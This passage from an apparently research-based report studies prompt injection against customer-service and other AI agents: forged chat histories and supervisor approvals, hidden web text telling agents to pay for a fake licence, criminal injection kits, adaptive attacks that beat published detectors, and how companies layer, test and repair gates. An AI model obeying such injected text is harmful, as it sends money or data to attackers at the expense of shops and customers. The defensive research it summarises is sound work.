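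Eight of the plugins, used on about 8,000 of the sites, stored the conversation in the visitor's browser, which sent the history back to the chatbot with each new message. The plugins didn't check whether anyone had changed the history, so a visitor could insert a fake message that appeared to come from the chatbot's operator. These fake messages made the researchers' attacks three to eight times as likely to succeed. An input gate that checks only the customer's newest message would miss them.

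Another weakness allowed indirect injection. Fifteen plugins could copy website text into the chatbot's reference material without separating the shop's own words from customer reviews. In a random sample of online shops, about 13% had already given their chatbots text that outsiders could write.

These figures measure exposure, not attacks. A shop's chatbot could have either flaw for years without anyone exploiting it. This distinction is easy to lose when a figure is quoted without its source, so it helps to check whether a percentage of "vulnerable deployments" counts systems that somebody attacked or systems that a tester found could be attacked. Kaya and colleagues report that the flaws in the most widely used plugin have since been fixed, but that many of the other plugins were still vulnerable at the time of writing.

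### What criminals are doing

The attacks on bunq's assistant, on Zenity's replica of a customer-service agent and on the agents that De Ceukelaire tested were all demonstrations by researchers. They prove that the weaknesses were real, but the number of such demonstrations depends on how many researchers are looking and what companies pay for reports. There is less evidence of criminals using prompt injection, and so far it mostly concerns other kinds of agent.

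The best-documented case is a set of web pages that try to make AI agents pay for something worthless. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site posing as documentation for programming software. The attacker hid text in the page telling any AI agent working on a coding problem that it needed a $3 licence key, payable by card or to a cryptocurrency wallet. The attacker also filled the page with search terms so that agents would find it. Zscaler traced ten similar projects to the same attacker. A second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and instructed AI systems to rank the fake site first.

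Zscaler tested the payment page on an agent running each of 26 models, with pretend money and no spending limit. Four models paid, two Llama and two Gemini. The fake DeBank site fooled one model when the agent had only that site, and a different model when the agent could compare it with other websites but not the real one. It fooled none when the agent also had the real site.

It is unclear whether the payment scam has ever fooled a real agent. The wallet had received some money, but SC Media reports that none of the payments matched the amount on the page. They may have come from an earlier fraud. But any card payments wouldn't appear in the wallet's history.

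Zscaler's research director told SC Media that the attacker may have chosen small amounts to stay within agents' spending limits. If so, that is another reason to cap an agent's total spending as well as each payment. Zscaler sells products that detect these pages, so it has a reason to publicise them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) covers the same two campaigns under the same title, so the three articles describe one investigation.

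Criminals have also begun selling tools for making injections. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* found subscriptions advertised on closed forums in July 2026, starting at about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. One PDF looked like a confidentiality agreement but contained an instruction to send every spreadsheet to an outside address. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would read that instruction, because of where it sat in the file.

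Support teams routinely receive emails and PDFs, so this matters more to customer service than the fake coding site does. But an advertisement doesn't show how many people have bought the tool or whether it works. Proofpoint says that criminals haven't attacked AI systems on the scale many security leaders expected, because tricking people still works well enough. Proofpoint sells email security, so this claim runs against its commercial interest, which makes it more believable.

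Dave Gerry, chief executive of the security company Bugcrowd, predicts in Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* that attacks on agents will quickly become the most common way to break into companies. He gives no figures, and Bugcrowd would gain business if the prediction came true.

None of this evidence covers the most obvious attacker in customer service, an ordinary customer who tries a trick from social media to get a discount. Because that customer doesn't plant anything on a web page or buy anything on a criminal forum, the only record of the attempt is in the company's own conversations.

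### Why a gate's log undercounts attacks

A log of the messages that a company's input gate flagged can include genuine messages and omits any injections the gate missed, so it isn't a reliable count of attacks. In the invented month, the log would contain 2,400 messages, of which 2,000 were genuine. Staff could remove the genuine messages by reading them, but they couldn't use the log to find the 100 injections that the gate missed.

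Changes over time are even harder to interpret. Suppose attackers find better wording, and the next month brings 800 injections, of which the gate catches only 40%. The log now contains 320 real attacks instead of 400, a 20% fall, although attacks have risen by 60% and the number reaching the model has gone from 100 to 480. Logged attacks can also rise when a company improves its gate, because the gate now catches attacks it used to miss.

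Dividing the number of caught attacks by the gate's catch rate gives an estimate of the total, but that rate normally comes from a test set, and real attackers may write differently. If the gate caught 400 attacks and its test-set rate is 80%, the estimate is 500. If it catches only 40% of real attacks, the actual total is about 1,000.

The log also omits every route that the gate doesn't cover, such as the payment description in the bunq attack.

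### Estimating what the gate missed

To fix this, the company has people read a random sample of the conversations that the gate didn't flag. They read each conversation in full, including any records and tool results that the agent received.

If reviewers read 3,000 of these conversations and find no injections, the true rate could still be above zero. If a share *p* of all unflagged conversations contained an injection, the chance of picking 3,000 clean ones would be (1 − *p*)^3000. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. For any large sample with no injections, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

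A rate of 0.1% allows 1,000 injections per million conversations. The gate in the invented month let through only 100 per million, and a sample of 3,000 conversations would miss all of them about 74% of the time. Lowering the limit takes a lot of reading, as the table shows for reviewers who spend two minutes on each conversation.

| Conversations read, all clean | Upper limit per million (95% confidence) | Hours of reading |
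|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

If the reviewers find any injections, they get a rough estimate of the rate as well as a limit. Two injections in 3,000 conversations would suggest about 670 per million, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to 2,400 per million.

All of these limits assume that reviewers recognise every injection they read. If they spot only half, the upper limit doubles. Reviewers also need the company's records to check claims, such as a claim that a manager approved a refund. A stronger model could do the first reading, much as Uber has one label a sample of its traffic, and that would make it practical to review 300,000 conversations. But the model would also miss some attacks, so people would have to check a random sample of the conversations it cleared.

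A company can learn more from the same effort by sampling the conversations where an attack would do the most damage. Suppose 20,000 of the million conversations ended in a refund. If reviewers read 3,000 of those, chosen at random, and find no injections, then probably no more than about 20 of the 20,000 contain one. That limit is much more useful than 1,000 across all million conversations, and the review takes the same 100 hours. The limit applies only to refunds, though, so the company would need another sample for conversations in which the agent opened customer records or read an uploaded file.

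## Whether several gates stop more than one, and what they cost genuine customers

When reviewers find injections that a gate missed, one response is to add another. The new gate improves security only if it catches attacks that the existing ones let through, and it will block some genuine customers either way.

### The arithmetic of gates in a row

Suppose a million conversations contain 2,000 injections, and the company runs three gates. In tests, its pattern rules miss 40% of attacks, its classifier misses 30% and its judge model misses 20%. If the gates fail independently, getting past one makes an attack no more likely to get past the others. The share that gets past all three is the product of the miss rates, 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.024, so 48 of the 2,000 injections reach the model.

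Now suppose the gates tend to miss the same attacks. The rules still let through 800 injections, but most of these are polite requests with no suspicious phrase, and the classifier and the judge each miss 80% of what reaches them. Then 800 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 512 injections reach the model, more than ten times as many as before.

Shared blind spots can't explain that whole increase. If the judge missed only 20% of this company's injections, no more than 400 could get past it. A total of 512 means the company's attacks are also harder than those in the tests. A company can check for both problems by running its own attacks through the whole stack instead of multiplying suppliers' figures.

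The same calculation applies to customers. If each gate wrongly blocks 0.5% of the 998,000 genuine conversations, about 98.5% (0.995³) get past all three, and the gates block about 14,900. In the independent case, the gates also stop 1,952 injections, so only about 12% of the blocked conversations are attacks.

| Gates in use | Injections reaching the model (independent) | Injections reaching the model (shared blind spots) | Genuine conversations blocked |
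|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 800 | 800 | 4,990 |
| Rules and classifier | 240 | 640 | 9,955 |
| Rules, classifier and judge | 48 | 512 | 14,895 |

Each extra gate blocks more genuine conversations per injection stopped than the one before. The rules block about four genuine conversations for every injection they stop. Adding the judge blocks another 4,940 genuine conversations to stop 192 more injections, or about 26 for each. If the gates tend to miss the same injections, adding the judge stops only 128 more, which raises the ratio to about 39.

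Overlap between gates limits the harm to customers, though. If all three gates flag the same harmless messages, the total stays at 4,990. Gates that work in similar ways may therefore add little security but also little harm to customers, while gates that work differently tend to add more of both.

### Do gates miss the same attacks?

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested the independence assumption on 1,119 actions that an agent might propose. A gate should block 560 of them. The gates were a set of 174 text patterns and four language models acting as judges. They checked tool calls, not customer messages, but companies use the same kinds of gate for both.

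| Pair of gates | Missed by each alone | Both should miss, if independent | Both actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Multiplying the miss rates predicted fairly well how many dangerous actions the rules and a judge would miss together, but two judges together missed almost five times as many as predicted. Yang also calculated how many independent gates would perform as well as each stack. On the stricter of two ways of counting misses, any two judges were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 independent gates, and all four together to only 1.65. The rules plus one judge were equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies made little difference.

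Judges fail together partly because the same cases are hard for all of them. Yang estimates that this shared difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of their extra joint failures, depending on the measure of difficulty. The data aren't enough to determine what explains the rest.

How well a gate performed alone was a poor guide to what it added to other gates. One set of extra rules reduced the original rules' misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions, but still caught a few that the judges had let through. A company should therefore judge an additional gate by which attacks it catches that the existing gates miss.

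Pattern rules are still not a strong defence. They missed 53% of the actions involving cloud services, which they weren't written for. Yang found no sign that the rules and the judges fail together, but had too few joint misses to rule it out. The attackers also did not adapt to the gates.

Yang's results also depended on whether dangerous actions that a gate referred to a person counted as caught. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those counted as caught and 9.8% if they didn't. For a refund agent, the lower figure applies only if an employee reviews the request before the money goes out.

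Testers can make a similar mistake by attacking each gate separately. Two gates may be weak against the same kind of request even though no single message gets past both. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) therefore tested jailbreak defences by taking the messages an attacker had developed against one safeguard and running them through all the others.

The main model's own resistance acts as a further layer, and multiplying its failure rate by that of the gates may work fairly well. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that injections missed by two production detectors succeeded 39% to 44% of the time, while those the detectors caught would have succeeded 37% to 46% of the time. The missed injections were about as effective as the caught ones, so a company can't assume that whatever gets past its gates is harmless. If the model in the invented example followed 40% of injections, about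 19 of the 48 would succeed.

### Studies that add or remove layers

In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues tested every combination of three layers on a customer-support chatbot with 500 help documents. The first layer screened the customer's message with pattern rules and a small classifier. The second labelled each piece of text by source, told the model whose instructions to follow and scanned the retrieved documents. The third checked the reply. They used 284 attacks and 224 genuine questions on three older models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B).

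The column of predictions multiplies the effects of the individual layers, as if they failed independently.

| Layers | Attacks that succeeded | Predicted if independent | Genuine questions blocked or altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | – | 0% |
| Message screen | 44.2% | – | 5.1% |
| Source labels | 51.8% | – | 1.3% |
| Reply check | 38.6% | – | 6.7% |
| Message screen and source labels | 31.5% | 32.1% | 5.8% |
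| Message screen and reply check | 26.7% | 23.9% | 6.9% |
| Source labels and reply check | 22.4% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 17.3% | 4.8% |

The full stack did better than predicted for layers that fail independently. This can happen when layers cover different routes, because the document scan can catch injections that the message screen never receives. But in that case the message screen and the source labels should have done especially well as a pair, and they only matched the prediction.

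The last column is harder to believe. The message screen receives the same questions whether or not other layers follow it, so the full stack should block or alter at least 5.1% of them, not 4.8%. Ahmed and colleagues suggest the rate is lower because the source labels leave fewer injections to trigger the reply check, but the genuine questions contained no injections. Their attack counts are also inconsistent, since the three sources they describe total 2,240 attacks but their table lists 2,840. The study is decent evidence that layers in different places help, but not that adding layers reduces the share of genuine questions blocked or altered. Even at 4.8%, the full stack would block or alter about 48,000 of 998,000 genuine conversations.

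Of the 32 attacks that got past all three layers, 12 used unfamiliar wording and 8 were soft suggestions in retrieved documents. Another 7 shifted the chatbot's behaviour too little to trigger the reply check, and 5 built up over several messages, so layers that check one message at a time can't detect them.

#### Where "73.2% to 8.7%" comes from

Articles about layered defence often quote a fall in attack success from 73.2% to 8.7%. The figures come from *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025). Ramakrishnan and Balaji wrote 200 basic attacks, expanded them to 847 with variations, and added three layers of defence one at a time.

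| Layers in place | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless texts wrongly flagged | Normal task performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Filter on retrieved text | 41.0% | 8.2% | 97.1% |
| Filter and stricter prompt | 23.4% | 6.4% | 95.8% |
| Filter, stricter prompt and reply check | 8.7% | 5.7% | 94.3% |

The fall holds under the test's conditions, which people quoting it tend to leave out. The seven models date from 2023 and include GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2. The attacker could plant text only in documents that the system retrieved, so the figures don't cover a customer who types an injection. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and Ramakrishnan and Balaji leave adaptive attackers for future work.

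The layers also weren't strictly gates in a row. Wrong flags fell as layers were added because the reply check could clear harmless text that the filter had flagged. This design is sensible, since a suspicious phrase matters less if the reply is normal, but it means the 5.7% can't be compared with the rate for three gates that can each block on their own.

#### When defences break each other

*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies. It combined 13 defences into 65 stacks of one to four defences each, and compared these with an undefended agent on office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. Each version of the agent attempted 40 ordinary tasks and faced 240 attacks.

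| Defences | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% |
| Markers around outside text, and a limit on available tools | 77.5% | 0.4% |
| A check on tool calls, and a cleaner for tool results | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Four defences: text marking, a check on tool calls and two cleaners | 5.0% | 0.0% |

No attack succeeded against the stack of four, but it completed only 2 of the 40 ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues traced 30 of the 38 failures to defences interfering with one another. In one case from a related stack, a defence that inserts marker characters into outside text changed the file number "3", and the software could no longer find the file. The same defence could alter an order number in a customer's record.

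Chen and colleagues repaired some of the damage by changing how one defence passed information to the next. The stack of four then completed 35% of tasks and still stopped every attack. But the pair in the table's second row did far better without any such change.

That pair combines a text defence with a control on tool calls. The tested pairs of this kind let through an average of 1.7% of attacks, compared with 7.1% for pairs that only changed or filtered text. This agrees with Yang's result that different kinds of gate complement each other better than similar ones.

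Fixed attacks can also be too easy to show whether a second gate helps. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that one gate, which cleans tool results, caught 99.53% of attacks in the AgentDojo test environment and wrongly flagged nothing. A second gate could hardly have improved that score, even if it would help against harder attacks.

### A small business's chatbot

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM-as-a-Service for Small Businesses*, tested two defences on a support chatbot for an online shop, All Table Sports Australia. GenTel-Shield, a trained detector, checks text before it reaches the model. Guard prompts are instructions in the system prompt to recognise and refuse injections. The test set had 250 genuine questions from the shop's records and 250 attacks adapted from an existing collection.

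GenTel-Shield alone had a recall of 81.6%, meaning it caught 204 of the 250 attacks and missed the other 18.4%. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that really were attacks, was 99.51%. That is 204 of 205 flagged messages, so the detector wrongly flagged one genuine question.

The detector's precision, the share of blocked messages that were attacks, was 99.51% in a test where half the messages were attacks. It would be much lower in a shop where attacks are rare. The detector wrongly flagged one of 250 genuine questions, a false-block rate of 0.4%. At that rate, in the example with 2,000 injections per million conversations, it would catch 1,632 attacks and block about 3,990 genuine customers, so its precision would be about 29%. With only 100 injections per million, its precision would be about 2%.

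Even the 0.4% is a rough estimate because it is based on a single message. The true rate could plausibly be between about 0.01% and 2.2%, which would mean blocking between about 100 and 22,000 of the 998,000 genuine conversations.

The study provides little evidence on whether two gates beat one, because the guard prompts left almost nothing for the detector to catch. On their own, the prompts caught every attack on two of the three models and 249 of 250 on the third, with no wrong flags. Adding the detector, GenTel-Shield, caught the last attack but introduced one wrong flag on each model. Xie and colleagues had refined the guard prompts by repeatedly testing them against known attack patterns, and they warn that the prompts may not work as well in other settings or against new attacks.

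#### No before-and-after figures from live agents

This test used prepared attacks on a deployed chatbot and did not measure what real attackers sent. No company seems to have published the number of injections reaching its live customer agent before and after it added gates. Uber reports its gate's error rates in production, but gives no figures from an earlier period for comparison.

A before-and-after comparison could mislead, because attackers may be busier in one month than the next. Shadow mode offers a fairer test because all the counts come from the same month. Staff can review a sample of what the new gate would have blocked, and count the attacks that the existing gates missed and the genuine customers who would have been turned away.

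### When attackers adapt to the gates

All the results so far come from attacks that did not adapt to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who could revise their text after seeing how each defence responded. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

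| Kind of defence | Defence tested | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that mark outside text or repeat the task | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detectors | Prompt Guard, Protect AI, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Separate detectors | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

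Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. The four defences not in the table also failed, including two designed mainly to stop jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition for more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the attackers together beat every defence, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases.

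This is strong evidence against trusting a low score on a fixed test, but weaker evidence about what would happen to a shop. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and those attacking detectors received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, whereas a customer normally learns only that a message was refused. Nasr and colleagues deliberately didn't measure how much effort an attacker would need to beat each defence. They also concede that detectors can usefully block unsophisticated attacks.

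All 12 defences were meant to recognise an injection or help the model resist it. None was a fixed limit on what the agent could do, such as a cap on refunds, so the results don't show that an adaptive attacker could get past a limit that the payment system enforces.

Nasr and colleagues report that combining detectors didn't solve the problem, but they give no separate rates for combinations. Chen and colleagues later measured this by tailoring 100 attacks to each of three complete stacks. Tailoring raised the success rate from 0.4% to 8% for the pair that marked text and limited tools, and from zero to 8% for the stack of four. The stack of four completed almost no ordinary tasks, yet it stopped no more of the tailored attacks than the pair did. These attacks succeeded far less often than those in Nasr and colleagues' tests, but the two studies used different attack methods and tasks.

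The main models have also improved since 2025, as the test results for Claude Opus 5 showed. Uber's gate stopped most attempts by adaptive AI attackers.

If a company retrains its detector on an attack that succeeded, the detector may stop that attack but also flag more harmless content. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), retraining a detector on malicious pop-ups reduced successful attacks from 91.5% to zero on one web agent and from 87.0% to zero on another. But false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% on the first agent and 76.7% on the second, probably because the detector had learned to flag pop-ups in general.

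### Would real attackers go to that trouble?

Someone trying to get a free pair of headphones may paste in a trick from social media and give up when it fails. If most attackers behave like this, results on fixed attacks reflect real conditions better than Nasr and colleagues' tests do. There is little evidence on real attacks. Khodayari and colleagues found mostly copied injections on web pages, but their search method was more likely to find copied ones.

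A company can also make it harder for attackers to keep trying by limiting how many messages a customer sends, suspending accounts after repeated blocks, or handing the conversation to an employee. Ahmed and colleagues propose an alert when one conversation triggers several blocks or warnings within a few turns, though they don't report how well it works.

The value of such a limit depends on how good the gates are. Suppose the company suspends an account after five blocked messages. If each attempt has an independent 2.4% chance of passing the gates, as in the first invented example, the attacker has about an 11% chance of getting at least one message to the model before the suspension. If the gates share blind spots and each attempt has a 25.6% chance, the attacker's overall chance rises to about 77%. An attacker who learns from each refusal would do better than either figure suggests.

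Attackers can get around a limit by starting again. On a shop's public chat, they can often do this without an account, whereas opening a second account at a bank takes real effort. They can also download an open detector such as Prompt Guard and test messages against it privately, so the company receives only messages that got past the detector.

An attacker can also succeed within five attempts. Chen and colleagues gave an automated attacker full knowledge of each of three stacks and up to five attempts per task. It succeeded against each stack on one task out of eight or ten. Most customers would know less about the stack than this attacker did, but the result suggests that a limit of five attempts can't be relied on to stop attacks.

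Bans work badly against indirect injection. When a gate finds an injection in a payment description, the conversation belongs to the customer who received the payment, so suspending the account would punish the victim. Bans based on a simple count of triggers can also hurt customers whose harmless messages trigger a gate, because they are likely to rephrase and trigger it again, as a persistent attacker would. Passing the conversation to an employee is slower but avoids locking the customer out.

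The argument that attackers won't bother to adapt their messages is reasonable when the potential loss is small. It fails when one success is worth hundreds of attempts, or when someone posts a working message online, because other attackers can then use it without adapting anything themselves.

### Lost work and added delay

Counting only blocked messages understates how much gates harm genuine customers, because an agent can also fail a customer without refusing anything. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, measured this with CT0, a small cybersecurity model that can both work as an agent and guard one. Its quick mode only scores text, while its slower mode writes out an answer. The test used 32 tasks from AgentDojo, each run once without an attack and twice with one.

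| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 64 | 23 of 32 |
| Quick mode | 4 of 64 | 13 of 32 |
| Slower mode | 2 of 64 | 22 of 32 |

The quick guard stopped three quarters of the successful attacks, but the agent completed ten fewer ordinary tasks. The slower guard stopped more attacks and let the agent complete more ordinary tasks, so the loss isn't inevitable. A guard made of fixed text patterns stopped every attack, but the test used only two kinds. With that guard, the agent completed 18 of the 64 tasks under attack, compared with 42 without any guard.

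Blocking an injected document often loses the information the customer asked for. In another of Mayoral-Vilches's tests, each document contained an injection and three facts the user wanted. With the quick guard on, the agent made 26 unrequested tool calls in 165 attacks, down from 29, but it completed 118 requests, down from 136.

Without a guard, the general-purpose model that CT0 was built from made no unrequested tool calls in this test and completed all 165 requests. With the guard, it completed only 144, and there were no unrequested calls for the guard to prevent. A company that upgrades to a more resistant model should therefore test whether its old gates still help.

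Defences built into the model can make it ignore text it should have used. According to *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026), every defence tested on open-weight models reduced obedience to injected instructions but also made the models ignore more text. In cases where Llama 3.1 8B was hijacked without a defence, adding SecAlign made it handle the text correctly 54.0% of the time and ignore it 36.6% of the time. With DefensiveTokens, the figures were 26.8% and 60.3%. A support agent that ignores part of a customer's email may give a confident but incomplete answer, and a log of blocked messages would not record it.

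Some layered defences interrupt legitimate work much less. *LivePI* (2026) reports that a two-layer defence stopped every attack in its tests. On a separate set of ordinary office and coding tasks, the defence sent 0.89% of tool calls for review and blocked one call (0.11%). Those tasks didn't involve customers, so a refund agent's calls might need review more often.

Delay depends on what the gates are and how the company arranges them. When checks run one after another, their delays add up, but checks that run at the same time take only as long as the slowest. Few customers would notice the delays reported in two studies. Ahmed and colleagues' three layers added a median of only 61 milliseconds, mostly because they used small models. Ramakrishnan and Balaji report 23 milliseconds for each retrieval and 45 for each reply, about 2% of the time GPT-4 took to answer.

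Defences that call a large model at every step are much slower. In Chen and colleagues' tests, an ordinary task took an average of 15 seconds with no defence and 23 seconds with the text markers and tool limit. With the tool-call check and the cleaner, it took more than 15 minutes. The stack of four took only 11 seconds, presumably because most of its runs broke down early. Attackers can also overload a gate. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used text that made language-model guards reason for so long that agents ran up to 148 times slower.

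## How logged injections are turned into red-team tests and new defences

When an injection succeeds against a live agent, the log can show which defences failed and in what order. A company can rebuild the attack as a test, use it to look for related weaknesses, and check a fix before customers depend on it. Google, Uber, Cisco and others have published how they do this, but most describe the procedure in far more detail than its results, and the best-measured example deals with jailbreaks, not prompt injection.

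### One forged approval, from log entry to permanent test

Suppose a shop's agent sends an $80 refund for a speaker to a card that the customer named in the chat. The customer's message included a fake forwarded note from a supervisor approving the refund to that card. The input gate passed the message, the model treated the note as genuine, and the refund tool checked the amount but not the card. Staff find the case a week later while reading a random sample of conversations that ended in a refund.

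#### Recording the attack and removing personal data

A log of only blocked messages would omit this one, because the gate allowed it. Staff need the message, the gate's decision, the agent's reply, and every tool call with its result. They also need the version numbers of the gate, the model and the system prompt, or they may test a system that differs from the one that failed.

Companies differ in how much they log. Mola, Guo and Potts write in *Evaluating our AI Guard application to improve quality and control cost* that Datadog records prompts, model output and the details of every tool call for its internal agents. Pal and colleagues explain that Uber's routine records contain the gate's decision, the policy version and the outcome, but no customer text. When Uber does keep text, it takes samples, strips out what it doesn't need, limits who can read them and deletes them after a set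 period. This protects customers, but Uber has no text to build a test from if an attack falls outside the sample.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that removes sensitive values before storing anything, but keeps the structure that later tests depend on. The shop would do this by replacing each real value with its own invented one. If the software replaced both card numbers with the same placeholder, nobody could tell that the money had gone to the wrong card.

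#### Grouping copies and confirming labels

A search of the log finds 11 more messages with nearly the same note, perhaps because someone posted the trick online. If the shop used half of the 12 to repair its gate and the other half to check the repair, the gate could pass just by recognising the wording. Uber therefore groups near-duplicates, related conversations and attacks from the same campaign, and uses each whole group either to make repairs or to check them. It also limits how many examples can come from one source, so that one busy attacker can't dominate the tests.

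Staff then look up the orders behind the 12 messages. In two cases a supervisor had approved the refund, and the customer had forwarded the genuine email. Those two become examples of harmless messages.

Attacks mislabelled as harmless are particularly damaging because they inflate the measured rate of false blocks. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, describe how Cisco updates its guardrails and argue that labelling errors must be rarer than the false blocks a company will accept. If 1% of the messages labelled harmless were really attacks, a perfect gate would appear to block 1% of genuine customers, and the shop could not confirm that it had met a target of 0.1%.

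#### Writing variants and harmless partners

To write useful variants, the shop first has to decide which parts of the attack it can change. *LivePI* splits an injection into its place of entry, its technique and the attacker's goal. One technique, approval-chain spoofing, closely resembles the forged note because it uses an invented review trail to make an unauthorised action look approved. The benchmark combines ten techniques, five goals and three places of entry to make 150 of its 169 test cases.

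The shop can do the same on a smaller scale. It writes the forged approval in five forms, such as an email thread or a chat transcript. It pairs each form with three goals: a refund to a new card, a changed delivery address, and a look at another customer's order. It then puts each version in the chat, in an attached PDF and in an order's notes field, which makes 45 attacks. It also writes a harmless version of each attack, in which the approval is real and appears in the shop's records.

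Larger companies automate this step. Gavish writes that Google reproduces each newly discovered attack, checks whether it is a duplicate, and files it by technique and impact, then uses software to generate variants. The new workflow increased Google's output of synthetic data by 75%, though Gavish doesn't say how much that improved detection.

#### Running the tests and repairing what failed

The shop runs all 90 messages through a copy of the whole agent. The copy has the usual gates and tools, but its customers and money are invented. Suppose the gate blocks 12 of the 45 attacks and the model refuses 20 of the 33 that reach it. The other 13 succeed, with nine sending refunds to new cards and four changing a delivery address. A test of the gate alone would have found 33 misses without showing which could harm the shop.

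Adding the refund checks described earlier, on the payment method and the shop's own record of approvals, is a better response to a missed injection than retraining the gate. These checks would stop all nine refund attacks however the attacker words them. The address tool needs a similar check. A gate retrained to block forged approvals would block real ones too, and testing it on the harmless partners would show this before it went live.

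Logged false alarms can also lead to fixes. Datadog's guard once flagged a request for help with maths because it misclassified Python code in the model's explanation as an attempt to inject code. Mola and colleagues report that engineers found the cause in the recorded conversation and adjusted the classifier without reducing the number of attacks it caught.

#### Keeping the test

The shop then adds selected variants and their partners to a permanent test set. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact, fixed set that covers a company's core tasks and past failures. The tests run automatically whenever the company changes the model, the prompts or how it ranks search results, or makes a major update to its documents.

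### What a replay can and can't test

An agent may respond differently when it receives the same attack twice, and its tools may return different data. Developers can avoid this by saving every response from the model and the tools, then replaying the whole run from the record. But a full replay can't test a repair. The refund tool never runs, so the replay returns the recorded $80 refund even if developers have fixed the tool.

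Chawla and Koul's tool, Chronicle, can replay part of a recorded run and execute the rest. In the shop's case, it would replay the model's request for a refund to the new card and run the repaired refund tool on it. The test would pass if the tool refused the request.

Chawla and Koul of Microsoft tried this on six incidents, including an injection that switched the destination account for a payout. In all six, the partial replay failed on the original code and passed on the repaired code, while the full replay failed on both. They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools to imitate programming mistakes. The partial replays detected 51 of these changes and the full replays detected none. Most of the undetected changes made no difference to the recorded incident, and none let the original unsafe action through. But each recording tests only one input, so it makes sense to keep variants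 as well.

The six incidents were small, and Chawla and Koul built them with simulated models. The study therefore shows that partial replay works as designed, but not how many faults it would find in a real agent.

Partial replay also works better for testing repairs to tools than repairs to prompts. If the shop rewrites the system prompt, the model has to run live, and one clean run is weak evidence that the repair worked. An agent that still obeyed the forged note 5% of the time would pass a single test 95% of the time. The shop would need 59 clean runs in a row to be 95% confident that the rate was below 5%.

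*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank NatWest tested an agent that asks customers about fraud, scams and disputed payments, then directs them to the right team. Testers attacked the agent through an interface much like the real one. They inserted false chat histories, manipulated code, wrote in other languages and tried to extract the agent's internal reasoning. Developers then changed the guardrails' prompts and the way the system handled input, and software replayed the original attacks on the repaired agent.

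Atreya and colleagues report that the repairs worked and that the system reliably rejected invented chat histories, which had succeeded against the small-business chatbots described earlier. They don't report how many attacks they replayed or whether reworded versions would also fail. They found that the input gate detected prompt injection and hate speech with more than 98% accuracy, but this combined figure doesn't show how often the gate missed injections. The replayed attacks came from testers, not customer logs, so the study covers only the later part of the cycle.

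### Sangfor's self-updating gate

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has automated most of the cycle for the gate it sells. Since April 2026, it has updated the gate mainly through a system called SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails). *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and its results. SESG covers jailbreaks and harmful content in single exchanges, so any lessons for prompt injection are by analogy.

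The gate is a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters that labels each exchange as harmful or harmless. Each update targets one kind of message that the current version handles badly.

#### What triggers an update

The first trigger is a new jailbreak technique. Sangfor's security staff collect new techniques from customers, internal red-team exercises, research papers and online forums. For each one, they write a description and gather at least 30 examples.

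The other trigger is a kind of harmful content that the gate never learned to recognise. These messages are worded normally, so nothing about their form looks like an attack. Customers report most of them. One example would be a bank noticing that the gate allows requests for help with gambling. SESG also searches live traffic for unfamiliar subjects, using a novelty score. It converts each message *x* into an embedding, finds the ten most similar training examples *x*₁ to *x*₁₀, and averages their distances from the message:

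novelty(*x*) = (1/10) × the sum of [1 − similarity(*x*, *x*ᵢ)] for *i* = 1 to 10

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. A message nearly identical to ten training examples scores close to 0, while one with an average similarity of 0.6 scores 0.4. SESG scores each training example against the rest and sets the cut-off at the value that 99% of those scores fall below.

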